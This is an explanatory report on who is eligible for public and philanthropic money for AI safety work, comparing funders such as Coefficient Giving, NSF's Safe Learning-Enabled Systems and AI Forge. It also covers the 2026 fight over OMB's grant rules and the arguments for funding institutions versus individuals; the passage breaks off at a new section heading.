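# Who can receive public and philanthropic money for AI safety work

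## What an eligibility rule decides, and who funds AI safety work

Governments, charitable foundations and some companies pay outside researchers to help make AI systems safe, and their eligibility rules differ a good deal. An eligibility rule is a condition that an applicant must meet before anyone judges the merit of the proposal. Most government programmes pay registered institutions, often only domestic ones. Many philanthropic funders will also consider people working alone, new organisations and applicants abroad.

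For these funders, AI safety work covers technical research, policy research, and training people to do either. The technical research centres on alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body) describes as developing AI systems that act according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 technical areas, including ways of getting past a model's safeguards, methods for reading its internal workings, and tests of whether it can hide dangerous abilities. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, changed its name to Coefficient Giving later that year. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* adds courses, workshops, reading groups and podcasts. Research that only makes AI systems more capable or more useful does not count as safety work, even where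 one foundation funds both kinds of research.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It gave $160 million in a single grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than any other philanthropy in the field gave in all of 2025.

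For the rest, the best overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a platform where donors fund public proposals. The philanthropic figures below come from its 1 November 2026 edition, except Coefficient's, which come from Coefficient itself. The figures for UK AISI come from DSIT, the British science ministry.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure covers |
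|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own count of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly money it steers for other donors; a target it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | All its causes, animal welfare included |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | about $100M | Money raised, according to a job advertisement |
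| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet running | about $45M | First grant round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communications to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Mainly academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11M | Small, fast grants to people and new projects |
| UK AISI | £66M | £60M | The whole institute, by financial year |

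The column can't be summed to get a total for the field, because some dollars appear in it twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and Moskovitz is personally paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 round alongside the fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn. Both men also back Lightcone Commons. Some entries are also uncertain. Manifund has a second 2026 estimate for the Tactical Opportunities Fund that is $15 million lower. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would hit several of these funders at once.

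Public money is harder to measure because a national institute's budget also pays for its own scientists. UK AISI funds outside researchers mainly through grant programmes. The largest is the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million that, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, backs some 60 projects. UK AISI has also run a £5 million Challenge Fund for security research. Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds research teams under its Safeguarded AI programme. In the United States, the newest programme is AI Forge, which the defence research agency DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF). It funds university projects on understanding, controlling and securing AI systems, with budgets capped at $1.5 million each in the first cycle.

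According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It is hard to believe that government still led in 2026 in money open to outside applicants. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, roughly ten times the size of the entire Alignment Project. Government funding is much larger if it includes the running costs of government institutes, but applicants never receive that money.

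Public and private money are also less separate than the table implies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences all support the Alignment Project. OpenAI said its contribution would not change how the fund picks projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. NSF ran an earlier programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. For an applicant, a programme is public because a government body runs the process and sets the conditions, and the original source of the money matters much less.

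### Eligibility and selection

Selection is the funder's choice among the applicants who are eligible. The difference shows up in what an applicant can do about a refusal.

A physicist at a US national laboratory who has a good plan for keeping AI agents under human authority cannot take part in AI Forge. DARPA and NSF accept only US universities and military academies into the programme, and its rules exclude national laboratory staff even as partners. Nobody will read her plan, however much she improves it. If a professor at an eligible university submits much the same idea, the programme's governing council will read it. If the council prefers other proposals and does not invite him to present, he has failed at selection, and he can improve the proposal and try again in about six months.

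Funders can count the applications they reject. When grantmaking.ai, a small initiative under Manifund, gave away $1 million in 2026, it reported funding 33 projects out of 581 applications. There is no such count of people like the physicist, who read the conditions and never applied. This makes it hard to measure what is lost because of eligibility rules.

Some cases don't fit neatly into either stage. A university may submit one AI Forge proposal per cycle, and if two arrive, the reviewers evaluate only the first that meets the requirements. A professor can therefore lose to a colleague before any reviewer has compared their ideas. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work and Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, so neither has an eligibility rule for outsiders to meet. Their staff decide whom to approach, and that decision replaces both stages.

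### What the rules test

Eligibility rules cover four things: legal form, location, the status of the person leading the work, and the ability to meet the funder's conditions. AI Forge has strict rules on all four.

Legal form means whether the applicant is a university, a charity, a company or a private individual. AI Forge accepts only a narrow range of these. The AI company Mercor, which announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026, accepts universities, nonprofits and some small companies, but it pays the institution rather than the researcher. Coefficient's capacity-building call is open to both individuals and organisations.

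A location rule can apply to where the applicant is registered or where its people work, which may differ. Mercor requires applicants to be based in the United States or the United Kingdom. Other funders may state only a preference. In its 2026 call, the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, strongly preferred people who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub, but it could still consider applicants elsewhere.

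Rules about a person's status cover employment, seniority, nationality and affiliations. The principal investigator (PI), the person responsible for an AI Forge project, must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their working time on it. Someone on an H-1B work visa may be the project's technical lead. Private funders also have rules about people, though these tend to concern conduct. For example, the organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence.

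Capacity to comply covers registration, accounts, audit and, for some government work, secure computing. An AI Forge proposal needs a letter of endorsement signed by the university's administration, and the winners must meet basic federal standards for protecting information. Philanthropies also check, but usually later. Open Philanthropy made its 2025 awards conditional on legal due diligence, a set of checks on identity, finances and legal risk, and warned that new organisations would face more of it. A check at that stage is not strictly an eligibility rule, because someone has already judged the proposal, but an applicant without proper accounts may still be refused after doing more work.

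### The recipients, and the forms money takes

Arguments about these rules keep returning to six kinds of recipient.

- A professor has a university that can act as host organisation, the registered body that signs the grant agreement, receives the money and answers for it. Most public programmes have this person in mind.
- A doctoral student has a university too, but rarely the standing to commit it. Open Philanthropy let graduate students apply directly in 2025, for example to pay for more computing power.
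- An independent researcher works without an employer or host that can receive a grant. The options are a funder willing to pay individuals, such as BlueDot, or an arrangement with a willing organisation.
- A new nonprofit has the right legal form but little history for a funder to check. It may still get a lot of money: Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for founders, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million depending on the stage.
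- A company can sign an agreement and keep accounts as well as any university, but it has owners who may profit from the money.
- A foreign organisation is foreign only in relation to a particular funder. A Canadian university cannot lead an AI Forge project, whatever its record, while UK AISI presents the Alignment Project as a global fund.

The form of payment also matters, though people in the field often call every payment a "grant". A grant pays for a stated purpose and usually carries conditions on spending and reporting, whereas a gift leaves the recipient much freer. In 2025, Open Philanthropy capped indirect costs (administration, buildings and shared services) at 10% of a project's direct costs, and offered to route money through a university's gift office if the university waived indirect charges on gifts.

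Under a contract, the funder buys specified work and can require the supplier to deliver it, while a grant supports work whose results nobody can guarantee. AI Forge is closer to a contract, because Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers it, negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.

An equity investor receives shares in a company and can sell them at a profit if they rise, whereas a grant-maker gets no stake. Coefficient now makes both grants and equity investments. By default, it donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect.

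### Where the disagreement lies

Defenders of the usual public rules hold that a government should pay only institutions that can account for the money, and that a capable researcher can generally join one. Their main opponents want funders to pay anyone who can do the work, because the field is young and some talented researchers have no host institution. Others are more sceptical and argue that philanthropic money is less open than it looks, since a foundation willing in principle to pay anyone may still find most of its grantees through its own contacts. Reformers would open public programmes to more applicants while keeping the checks, for instance by letting an intermediary take on the paperwork.

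These positions differ on two questions of fact. The first is whether the rules keep able applicants out, or whether those people find a host or another funder and do the work anyway. If almost no able applicants are shut out, reform would achieve little and the defenders are right to leave the rules alone. The second is whether the rules explain who works in the field. The sceptics' case depends on the answer, because if eligibility explained most of the pattern, the funders' own choices could explain little of it.

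## The case for paying only accountable institutions

Defenders of the usual public rules argue that a government agency should pay only recipients that can show where the money went, repay what they misspent, and answer for the people who did the work. They reason that taxpayers, unlike a foundation's donor, don't choose to give the money and can't decide how many bad grants to tolerate.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes grant rules for the whole US government, makes a similar argument. Its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) proposes rewriting those rules. The stated aims include making sure that recipients do not waste or misuse tax dollars and that they face consequences when they fall short. Congress mostly wants agencies to spend the money as it directed, and it has written some conditions into law, especially on foreign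 influence.

Grant recipients are harder to hold to account than contractors, because the agency has not bought a result that it can insist on. A three-year project on whether AI models can hide dangerous abilities might end without a clear answer whether or not the researchers did the work, so the agency has to look at the records instead. According to NSF's main rulebook, the *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), accountability under NSF's standard type of award rests mostly on technical progress, financial accounting and fiscal reporting.

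An institution also remains responsible for a grant after the researcher leaves. If a professor joins an AI company halfway through a project, the university still has the equipment, the unspent money and the duty to report, and it can propose someone else to finish the work. When the grant went directly to a researcher who then takes the same job, the agency has to recover the money from a private person who has spent most of it on rent.

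NSF cites compliance as its reason for not giving money directly to unaffiliated people in the United States or to unaffiliated US citizens anywhere. Its *Pre-Submission Information*, the chapter on who may apply, states that anyone who takes federal money "must be able to demonstrate their ability to fully comply" with the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules on managing federal grants.

This reason is narrow. NSF does not claim that people without an institution do worse research, and it strongly encourages them to join an organisation that can meet the requirements. It also makes an exception for applicants to its postdoctoral fellowships, whom it does not count as unaffiliated. NSF can evidently deal with individual applicants when it has set up a programme for them, so the bar partly reflects its decisions about which programmes to set up.

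### What an applicant must have

Suppose four AI safety researchers in California have founded a nonprofit and want an NSF grant. The nonprofit has an acceptable legal form, but it needs several other things before anyone at NSF will read its proposal.

A nonprofit applying to the National Science Foundation (NSF) must first register in the System for Award Management (SAM), the US government's database of the organisations it pays. It needs an identifying number and an active registration, which it gets only after SAM has confirmed that it exists and the tax authority has done its own check. It must also certify in SAM that it complies with a list of government-wide conditions. NSF will not accept a proposal from an organisation whose registration is inactive. The nonprofit must renew every year, and if it forgets, NSF stops approving its awards and cannot process its payments. NSF cannot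 correct or override anything in SAM, so the applicant is responsible for getting errors such as a wrong address fixed. A group that only receives part of someone else's grant needs the number but not the full registration.

Next, an authorised representative has to sign for the organisation. At NSF, the researcher writes the proposal, but the representative submits it, and the award normally goes to the organisation, not the researcher. A university's representative usually works in a sponsored projects office, which handles grants full time, but the nonprofit's would probably be one of its four researchers. The signature commits the whole organisation to the project and to NSF's policies, and the legal risk of signing has been growing. Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* (2026), a law firm's review of the past year, describes new certifications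 on discrimination, immigration and foreign influence, some of which require an institution to assess all its conduct, not just the funded project. A false certification can expose the institution to a government lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which covers knowingly false claims for government money.

The nonprofit then has to show that it can manage the money. Before an award, an NSF branch reviews new recipients' accounting systems, internal controls and written policies. NSF normally reimburses costs the recipient has actually incurred, up to a fixed total, and each cost must be allowable, allocable and reasonable. Roughly, this means the rules permit that kind of spending, the cost belongs to this project, and a sensible buyer would have paid the price. If the nonprofit buys a server and uses it half the time for another funder's project, the nonprofit can charge NSF for only half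 the server and needs records that prove the split.

The NSF (2024) draft of a later edition of the guide lists other standards for recipients, including a conflict-of-interest policy, training in research ethics, research security, and procedures for property and purchasing. A university already has all of these because it holds hundreds of other grants. The nonprofit would have to create most of them for this grant. As a newcomer, it might also wait longer, because NSF warns of extra processing time for organisations with no NSF award in the past five years.

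Finally, audits matter less for small recipients than the argument suggests. Under the Uniform Guidance, an organisation must pay for a yearly independent audit (the "single audit") if it spends $1 million or more of federal money in its financial year. Greenberg Traurig's *Office of Management and Budget Releases Significant Changes to the Uniform Guidance* explains that OMB raised the threshold from $750,000 in its 2024 revision, which took effect that October. The smaller type of grant in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was worth at most $800,000, or about $270,000 a year if spread over three years. A nonprofit with no other federal money would therefore never reach the threshold.

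The rules require a small recipient to be auditable, but they don't ensure that anyone will audit it. NSF's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, can still audit it and run investigations that end in criminal charges. That is a real deterrent, though it applies to individuals as well as institutions.

The defenders' better argument is that the person who approves a payment should not be the person who receives it, which is a basic internal control. Four people can separate these roles, if a little awkwardly, but a researcher working alone can't, however honest they are and however good their records.

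### Companies, foreign organisations and foreign ties

Accountability explains why NSF turns away individuals, but it explains little about how NSF treats companies, which may keep better accounts than any university department. NSF says only that US companies with strong research capabilities "may be eligible". Where no specific call invites companies, it may fund one if the project is nationally important, has special resources available for it, or is especially good. It is most interested in joint projects between companies and universities. A US subsidiary of a foreign firm must contact NSF staff before it starts writing a proposal. Small businesses have a separate programme, where they must submit a short pitch and wait for an invitation before applying.

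These conditions make more sense as a judgement about what public research money is for than as a test of a company's accounts, since none of them concerns the quality of those accounts. A company can raise money from investors and keep the profits, so the judgement is reasonable, but it needs its own defence.

NSF rarely funds foreign organisations directly, and in a joint project it normally pays only for the American part. A US applicant that wants to pass money to a foreign partner has to explain why the partner can't get funding at home, why it would do the work more effectively than an American one, what unique expertise or facilities it brings, and what the United States would gain in education or research. A US university also has to justify spending the money at its own campus abroad.

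A Canadian university would have to answer the same questions whether its accounts were spotless or terrible. The questions rest on the principle that American taxpayers should benefit from American research money. That principle is awkward for AI safety, because a method for detecting deception in an AI model is useful in every country that runs the model, wherever it was invented. Even an American funder that cared only about Americans would want the best person to do the work. The requirement of unique expertise leaves room for a foreign group with a technique nobody in the United States has, but little room for one that is merely very good.

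NSF also has rules about what researchers owe to foreign governments. Since 20 May 2024, nobody who is currently party to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" can be one of the senior or key people on an NSF project. The phrase has a long legal definition, which NSF reproduces, and a programme has to meet both halves of it:

- The programme offers a person something of value, such as a salary, research money, free travel or an honorary title, in exchange for at least one of nine things. They include passing on unpublished American research without permission, recruiting other people to the programme, hiding the arrangement from an employer or funding agency, and signing a contract that is almost impossible to leave.
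- The sponsor is a country of concern (China, North Korea, Russia, Iran, or any other that the US Secretary of State designates), an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on certain US government lists.

The definition excludes ordinary academic activities, such as giving a talk, taking part in an open international exchange or writing a reference for a foreign student, unless an institution or programme on those lists funds or organises them. A professor can therefore normally present a paper in Shanghai, but cannot run a second laboratory there under a contract that forbids him to tell his American university about it.

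The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars NSF from funding a university that has an agreement with a Confucius Institute (a language and culture centre backed by the Chinese government) unless NSF's director grants a waiver. It also requires universities to report each year any support of $50,000 or more from sources associated with a country of concern. *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) describes how NSF applies both requirements, along with new duties to train researchers in security and keep supporting documents.

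A university can check a professor's disclosures to the government against what its contracts office knows, and it has a reason to do so because its other grants depend on its reputation. An individual applying alone could only vouch for himself. It's hard to know how often universities catch anything this way, but the reasoning is sound, and the check matters for AI research that a hostile government might want to copy.

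### The terms of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

A programme can be stricter than the general rules. The clearest case in AI safety is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF announced in February 2023. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and part of the money was philanthropic. The programme offered $20 million over two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, for research that would give strong grounds for believing that a system built on machine learning is safe. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. At each deadline, up to five would be worth at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four would be worth between $800,000 and $1.5 million over four years.

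The programme accepted applications only from accredited universities and colleges with a campus in the United States, and from US nonprofits directly associated with research or education, such as independent laboratories, museums and professional societies. It excluded companies, although the general guide leaves some room for them. The four researchers in California could have applied if they had finished their SAM registration in time, but a company was ineligible even if it had ten times their staff and a full set of audited accounts.

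NSF also allowed each investigator to appear in only one proposal per deadline, whether as leader, senior team member or consultant, and to hold a senior role on no more than two awards over the life of the programme. It said it would enforce these limits strictly to treat everyone fairly. A university could submit any number of proposals, whereas AI Forge allows each university one per cycle.

A limit per person makes sense in a large field, where it stops a few famous researchers from appearing on every application and saves reviewers some work. But AI safety was a small field in 2023. If three teams wanted advice from the same expert on the internal workings of neural networks, only one could name her, even as a consultant, and the other two had to find someone else or go without. NSF may still have been right to spread the money around, but the limit has nothing to do with audits or misuse.

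Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid, or write a letter of support. This rule fits the accountability argument. A funder that helps to pay for a public programme should not be able to steer the money back to its own staff, and a letter of support would have shown reviewers which proposals the co-funder favoured. The rule also placed little burden on applicants, who could find other advisers.

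Through the partnership, Open Philanthropy gained NSF's review process and reach into computer science departments, but it gave up its usual freedom to pay individuals with this money.

### How the rules stood in early December 2026

OMB and NSF have both been trying to rewrite these rules, and neither has finished.

| Document | Status | Effect on who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's 2024 guide | In force since 20 May 2024 | Bars unaffiliated individuals and anyone in a malign talent programme |
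| NSF's 2025 supplement | In force since 8 December 2025 | Adds the bar on universities with Confucius Institute agreements |
| OMB's rewrite of the Uniform Guidance | Proposed 29 May 2026; Congress has blocked it until 11 December | No sign of an opening for individuals; new conditions for recipients |
| NSF's replacement guide | Second draft; comments closed 27 November 2026 | No sign of an opening for individuals |

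The current round began with Executive Order 14332, the 2025 order on oversight of federal grants, which required OMB to revise the Uniform Guidance. NSF had already prepared a new edition of its guide for the 2026 fiscal year, but put it on hold to wait for OMB and issued the supplement instead. Besides the foreign-influence rules, the supplement contains modest relief. NSF raised the ceiling for early-stage exploratory grants from $300,000 to $400,000. It may now reserve the right to transfer ownership of a piece of equipment only if the price is above $10,000, up from $5,000.

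OMB's proposal is much more ambitious. The Uniform Guidance now binds grant recipients only through each agency's own regulations. OMB wants it to have the force of regulation directly, so that future changes apply across the government at once. *The Uniform Grants Regulation*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes OMB's description of separate agency rulemaking as "redundant". The Service's summary for members of Congress, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), picks out two changes that matter most to researchers. Senior political appointees would review proposals as part of the merit review, and awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where that applies. Agencies could also end a grant whenever they decided it was in their interest.

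The proposed rule would also require recipients to check their US workers through E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that someone may work in the country, according to ArentFox Schiff's *OMB Proposed Rule Would Codify Trump Administration Policy Requirements*. The law firm also lists some relief, including funding notices in plain language that an applicant can follow without hiring a consultant, and a ban on extra audits that no statute authorises. The Council on Foundations' *Regulation on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) lists prohibitions on foreign collaborations among the changes.

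OMB has proposed abolishing fixed amount awards, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Under such an award, the agency pays a set sum whatever the work costs and judges the recipient mainly on performance and results. NSF describes these awards as a way to reduce record-keeping for both sides. They are probably the best form of federal grant for a tiny organisation or an individual with no accounts department. Abolishing them would commit the government more firmly to judging recipients by how they account for their spending.

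Some parts of the proposal extend the accountability argument, but others work against it. A university agrees to be answerable for a grant because it knows the terms. If an official can cancel the grant when priorities change, the university may be left with a doctoral student it has promised to support for three more years. This is why many institutions that routinely accept audits and registration oppose the proposal. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), a campaign page from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, argues that the rule would shift control of spending away from Congress and from merit-based review.

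Congress has at least delayed the rule through a stopgap spending law, which President Trump signed on 2 September and which bars OMB from finalising the rule, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December. According to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), the Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. Because the law also kept the government open, the votes are weak evidence of what members think about grant rules.

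OMB has kept working on the rule. It held meetings with tribal governments in November before taking final action, and it has at least 164,000 public comments to deal with. Meanwhile, several agencies have started to copy parts of the proposal into their own policies, according to a letter of complaint to Congress from more than 100 organisations, reported in Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). The organisations named NASA, NSF and the energy, agriculture, education and housing departments.

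The next spending law will determine what happens after 11 December. The law firm Akin reported on 3 December that OMB was preparing for another stopgap until the end of March (*Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, and Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead work on spending bills in the House, has insisted that any final agreement block the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

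NSF has already backed away from OMB's proposed changes to the Uniform Guidance. In June 2026 it included some of them in a draft replacement for its guide, renamed the *Guidance on Financial Assistance*, and it received more than 3,000 comments by the 24 August deadline. The second draft, published on 28 October, drops the language that came from OMB's proposal, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biology societies that had objected to the first draft. NSF now intends to address any changes to the Uniform Guidance only after OMB makes them final. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) presents this decision as provisional. NSF aims to issue the finished guide in early to mid fiscal year 2027, or by about spring 2027.

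None of this looks likely to help independent researchers. NSF (2026) told applicants in July that it had based its new guide on a draft published in December 2024, which still listed unaffiliated individuals as ineligible. The changes that the Congressional Research Service summarised from OMB's proposal concern how agencies choose projects and when they can end them, not whether an individual can receive a grant. The fight in Washington is about who controls the money once an institution has applied, and both sides assume that the applicant will be an institution.

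### What the paperwork costs

Critics of the public system complain most often about the time it takes. NSF (2026) estimates that applicants spend an average of 120 hours on each proposal. With about 43,000 proposals, that comes to 5.16 million hours a year, or nearly 2,600 people working full time. NSF makes around 8,300 awards from those proposals, so applicants spend about 620 hours for every award.

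The ratio seems to have been better not long ago. In its 2024 guide, NSF expected to evaluate over 46,500 proposals and make over 12,900 awards, which at 120 hours per proposal would be about 430 hours per award. The two counts may not cover exactly the same things, but if they are comparable, most of the increase in hours per award comes from NSF making fewer awards, and little or none from new eligibility rules.

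Paperwork continues after the award. In 2018 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce it, surveyed thousands of researchers on federal grants. On average, they estimated that requirements such as writing proposals, reporting and compliance took up 44% of their research time, up from 42% in the 2012 survey. The true figure may be lower, since people may overestimate the time they spend on work they dislike, but even half as much would be a lot of expensive time.

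Defenders have a good reply to part of this. Most of the 120 hours presumably goes into writing the proposal, and any funder that wants a detailed plan will take up applicants' time, no matter who can apply. Funders can fix this by asking for less at the start. NSF sometimes does so with short concept outlines or preliminary proposals, which are meant to save people with little chance of funding from writing a full proposal. Letting individuals apply would not shorten proposals, and it would probably increase the number that fail.

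They can also argue that requiring a host organisation protects researchers from paperwork. The researchers in the 2018 survey had university staff to handle registration, accounts and certification, while someone without an institution would have to do all of that personally. This is true if the requirements stay as they are, but it is a weaker reply to someone who wants fewer requirements for small grants. An accounting system and a set of written policies cost about the same for a grant of $50,000 as for one of $1.5 million. A university spreads that cost over hundreds of awards, but the nonprofit in California would have to bear it for one.

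### Whether the checks prevent loss

The checks would be worth it if they saved enough money, but there is little evidence that they do. According to AIBS, which is campaigning against OMB's proposal, OMB conceded that it could not quantify the proposal's costs.

The most concrete figure comes from grants outside research. The Trump administration has been requiring grant recipients to justify each withdrawal of money in writing, under a policy it calls "defend the spend". Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department wants grantees to 'defend the spend'* reported that the Labor Department, which manages some career and technical education grants, had processed 7,600 payments worth $2 billion since September 2025 and flagged six. An education official offered the figure as evidence that the requirement was not a burden.

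It also shows that the requirement caught very little. Six of 7,600 payments were flagged, less than one in a thousand, and a flag means that a payment raised a question, not necessarily that anyone misused money. There are at least three possible explanations. Recipients may be honest anyway, in which case the check is unnecessary. They may be honest because they know they have to explain themselves, in which case it works well. Or the check may be too shallow to catch a dishonest recipient. The Education Department's version limits each justification to 255 characters, which would do little to stop someone from lying. Critics quoted in the same article argued that the requirement duplicates existing audits, budget approvals and monitoring.

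The figure also doesn't show how much money would have disappeared without the earlier eligibility checks, because every recipient it covers had already passed them. A better test would compare misspending on grants to institutions with misspending on awards to individuals, such as fellowships.

The strength of the accountability argument should depend heavily on the size of the grant. Suppose that one in twenty lone researchers took the money and did nothing, which is a pessimistic guess. On a stipend of $40,000, the expected loss would be $2,000, and reviewing the applicant's accounts and controls could easily cost more than that. On a grant of $1.5 million, the same rate would mean an expected loss of $75,000, which would justify a lot of checking. The argument is strong for the kind of grant that NSF offered under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but much weaker for a stipend that covers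 one person's living costs for six months.

Defenders would answer that a scandal harms an agency far more than the loss of the money. Congress votes on NSF's budget every year, and one story about a grantee who spent a public stipend on a holiday could do more damage than many projects that produced nothing. A private foundation can withstand such a story much more easily. This may well be the best explanation for why NSF tells someone who needs $40,000 to find a university first.

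## The case for paying whoever can do the work

The main opponents of the usual public rules would simply pay the person who needs $40,000. They think funders should judge whether an applicant can do the work, and that a university post is only a rough guide to that. Most people who argue this are philanthropic funders and their grantees, who benefit if others accept it, much as universities benefit from the opposite view.

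Supporters of this view start from the fact that the field is young. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply to its 2025 technical call even if they had barely thought about the research areas on its list, because it had seen many researchers switch into safety work and do it well. Much of the field's teaching has also taken place outside degree courses. Coefficient Giving lists among its past grants BlueDot's online courses, MATS's research and seminar programme in Berkeley, and ML4Good's bootcamps around the world. It would have had less reason to fund these programmes if universities were already training enough AI safety researchers.

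That is a good reason to welcome newcomers, but a weaker one to pay people without an institution, since a statistics professor who switches to AI safety still has a university. The case for paying people without an institution also depends on some newcomers being capable people who lack an academic post or the usual credentials. Coefficient Giving seems to think such people exist. In a call on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, it wrote that relevant experience comes in many forms and especially encouraged people without traditional academic credentials to apply. But in the same call, it said that it preferred nonprofit organisations and would set a higher bar for individuals and companies.

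The clearest argument from speed is EA Funds' case for its new Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds is a grantmaker within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes a movement for doing as much good as possible with one's time and money. It argues that opportunities rarely arrive on schedule, and that applicants who can't get money in time may take a PhD place or a secure job instead. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs.

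EA Funds also expects much more money to reach the field. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended philanthropic spending, which would leave the field short of organisations able to use it. Most new organisations start with small amounts of funding and take time to grow, so EA Funds wants to start funding them now. Taking applications from anyone also turns up projects that no funder would have thought to ask for.

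The Transformative AI Fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million in total and about $43,000 on average. EA Funds expects most grants of this kind to achieve little or nothing, and relies on an occasional great success to justify the rest. This reasoning is sound for a large portfolio but hard to disprove, because a fund with nothing to show after three years can always claim that the success is still to come, so donors need good records. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports and, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, has agreed to an outside evaluation, which Giving What We Can plans for early 2027.

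Some supporters of this view doubt that more applications and more staff to read them would help much. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers argues that a shortage of evaluators' time is not the main obstacle to spending billions well. He would prefer to improve the field's ability to notice important ideas that others have underrated. If he is right, a funder can accept applications from anyone and still reject the best applicant because nobody on its staff sees why the idea matters.

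### The 2025 technical call and what followed

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call is the best example of the argument in practice. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. People could send as many 300-word initial applications as they liked. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks, then invited promising applicants to send a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. The funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the proposal, so someone who took the recommended six weeks to write one would wait about four months in all.

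Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for computing power and access to AI models, salaries for a project lasting six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory, or the running costs of an existing research nonprofit. Graduate students were welcome. New research organisations could also get money, but they were held to a higher standard during selection, which founders could try to meet with a better plan.

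Open Philanthropy even told people to apply if they weren't sure they would accept the money, such as someone seeking a university post who might join a company instead. This is reasonable when the first step takes an applicant about an hour, but it would make little sense at NSF, where the average proposal takes 120 hours and a university has to sign it.

The call closed in April 2025, although Open Philanthropy accepted some late applications that summer. Coefficient Giving still listed it as closed in July 2026, but another call may follow. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with Coefficient's technical team, lists drafting a section of a future call and helping new organisations to start as possible tasks.

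Coefficient did run other open programmes in 2026. Its capacity-building programme accepts applications for full-time and part-time projects at any time, and it expects to make most decisions within three months. It also had a call on AI governance, which was open until January. According to an AI-generated summary on an effective altruism opportunities board, the call accepted independent applicants from any country and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year, though charities outside the United States might face extra checks.

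These programmes leave a gap. Suppose an independent researcher has spent two years doing good work on detecting deception in AI models and wants a salary for a third year. The capacity-building programme is mainly for training, events and media, and Coefficient doesn't primarily intend it for technical research. She isn't changing career or working on governance, and she doesn't want to found an organisation. She would have fitted the 2025 call easily, but in 2026 she would probably have to look elsewhere.

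Other funders did issue technical calls in 2026, but they were less useful to her than they looked. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists Schmidt Sciences grants of up to $1 million and others of $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. The call itself invited "individual researchers" from anywhere in the world, but the *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that whoever receives the money must have 501(c)(3) status, the main US legal status for charities, or an equivalent. Schmidt Sciences means individuals "at Universities or Research Institutions". Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call that closed in August 2026 and used Schmidt Sciences' money for some projects, describes eligible applicants in almost the same words.

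### Grants for changing career

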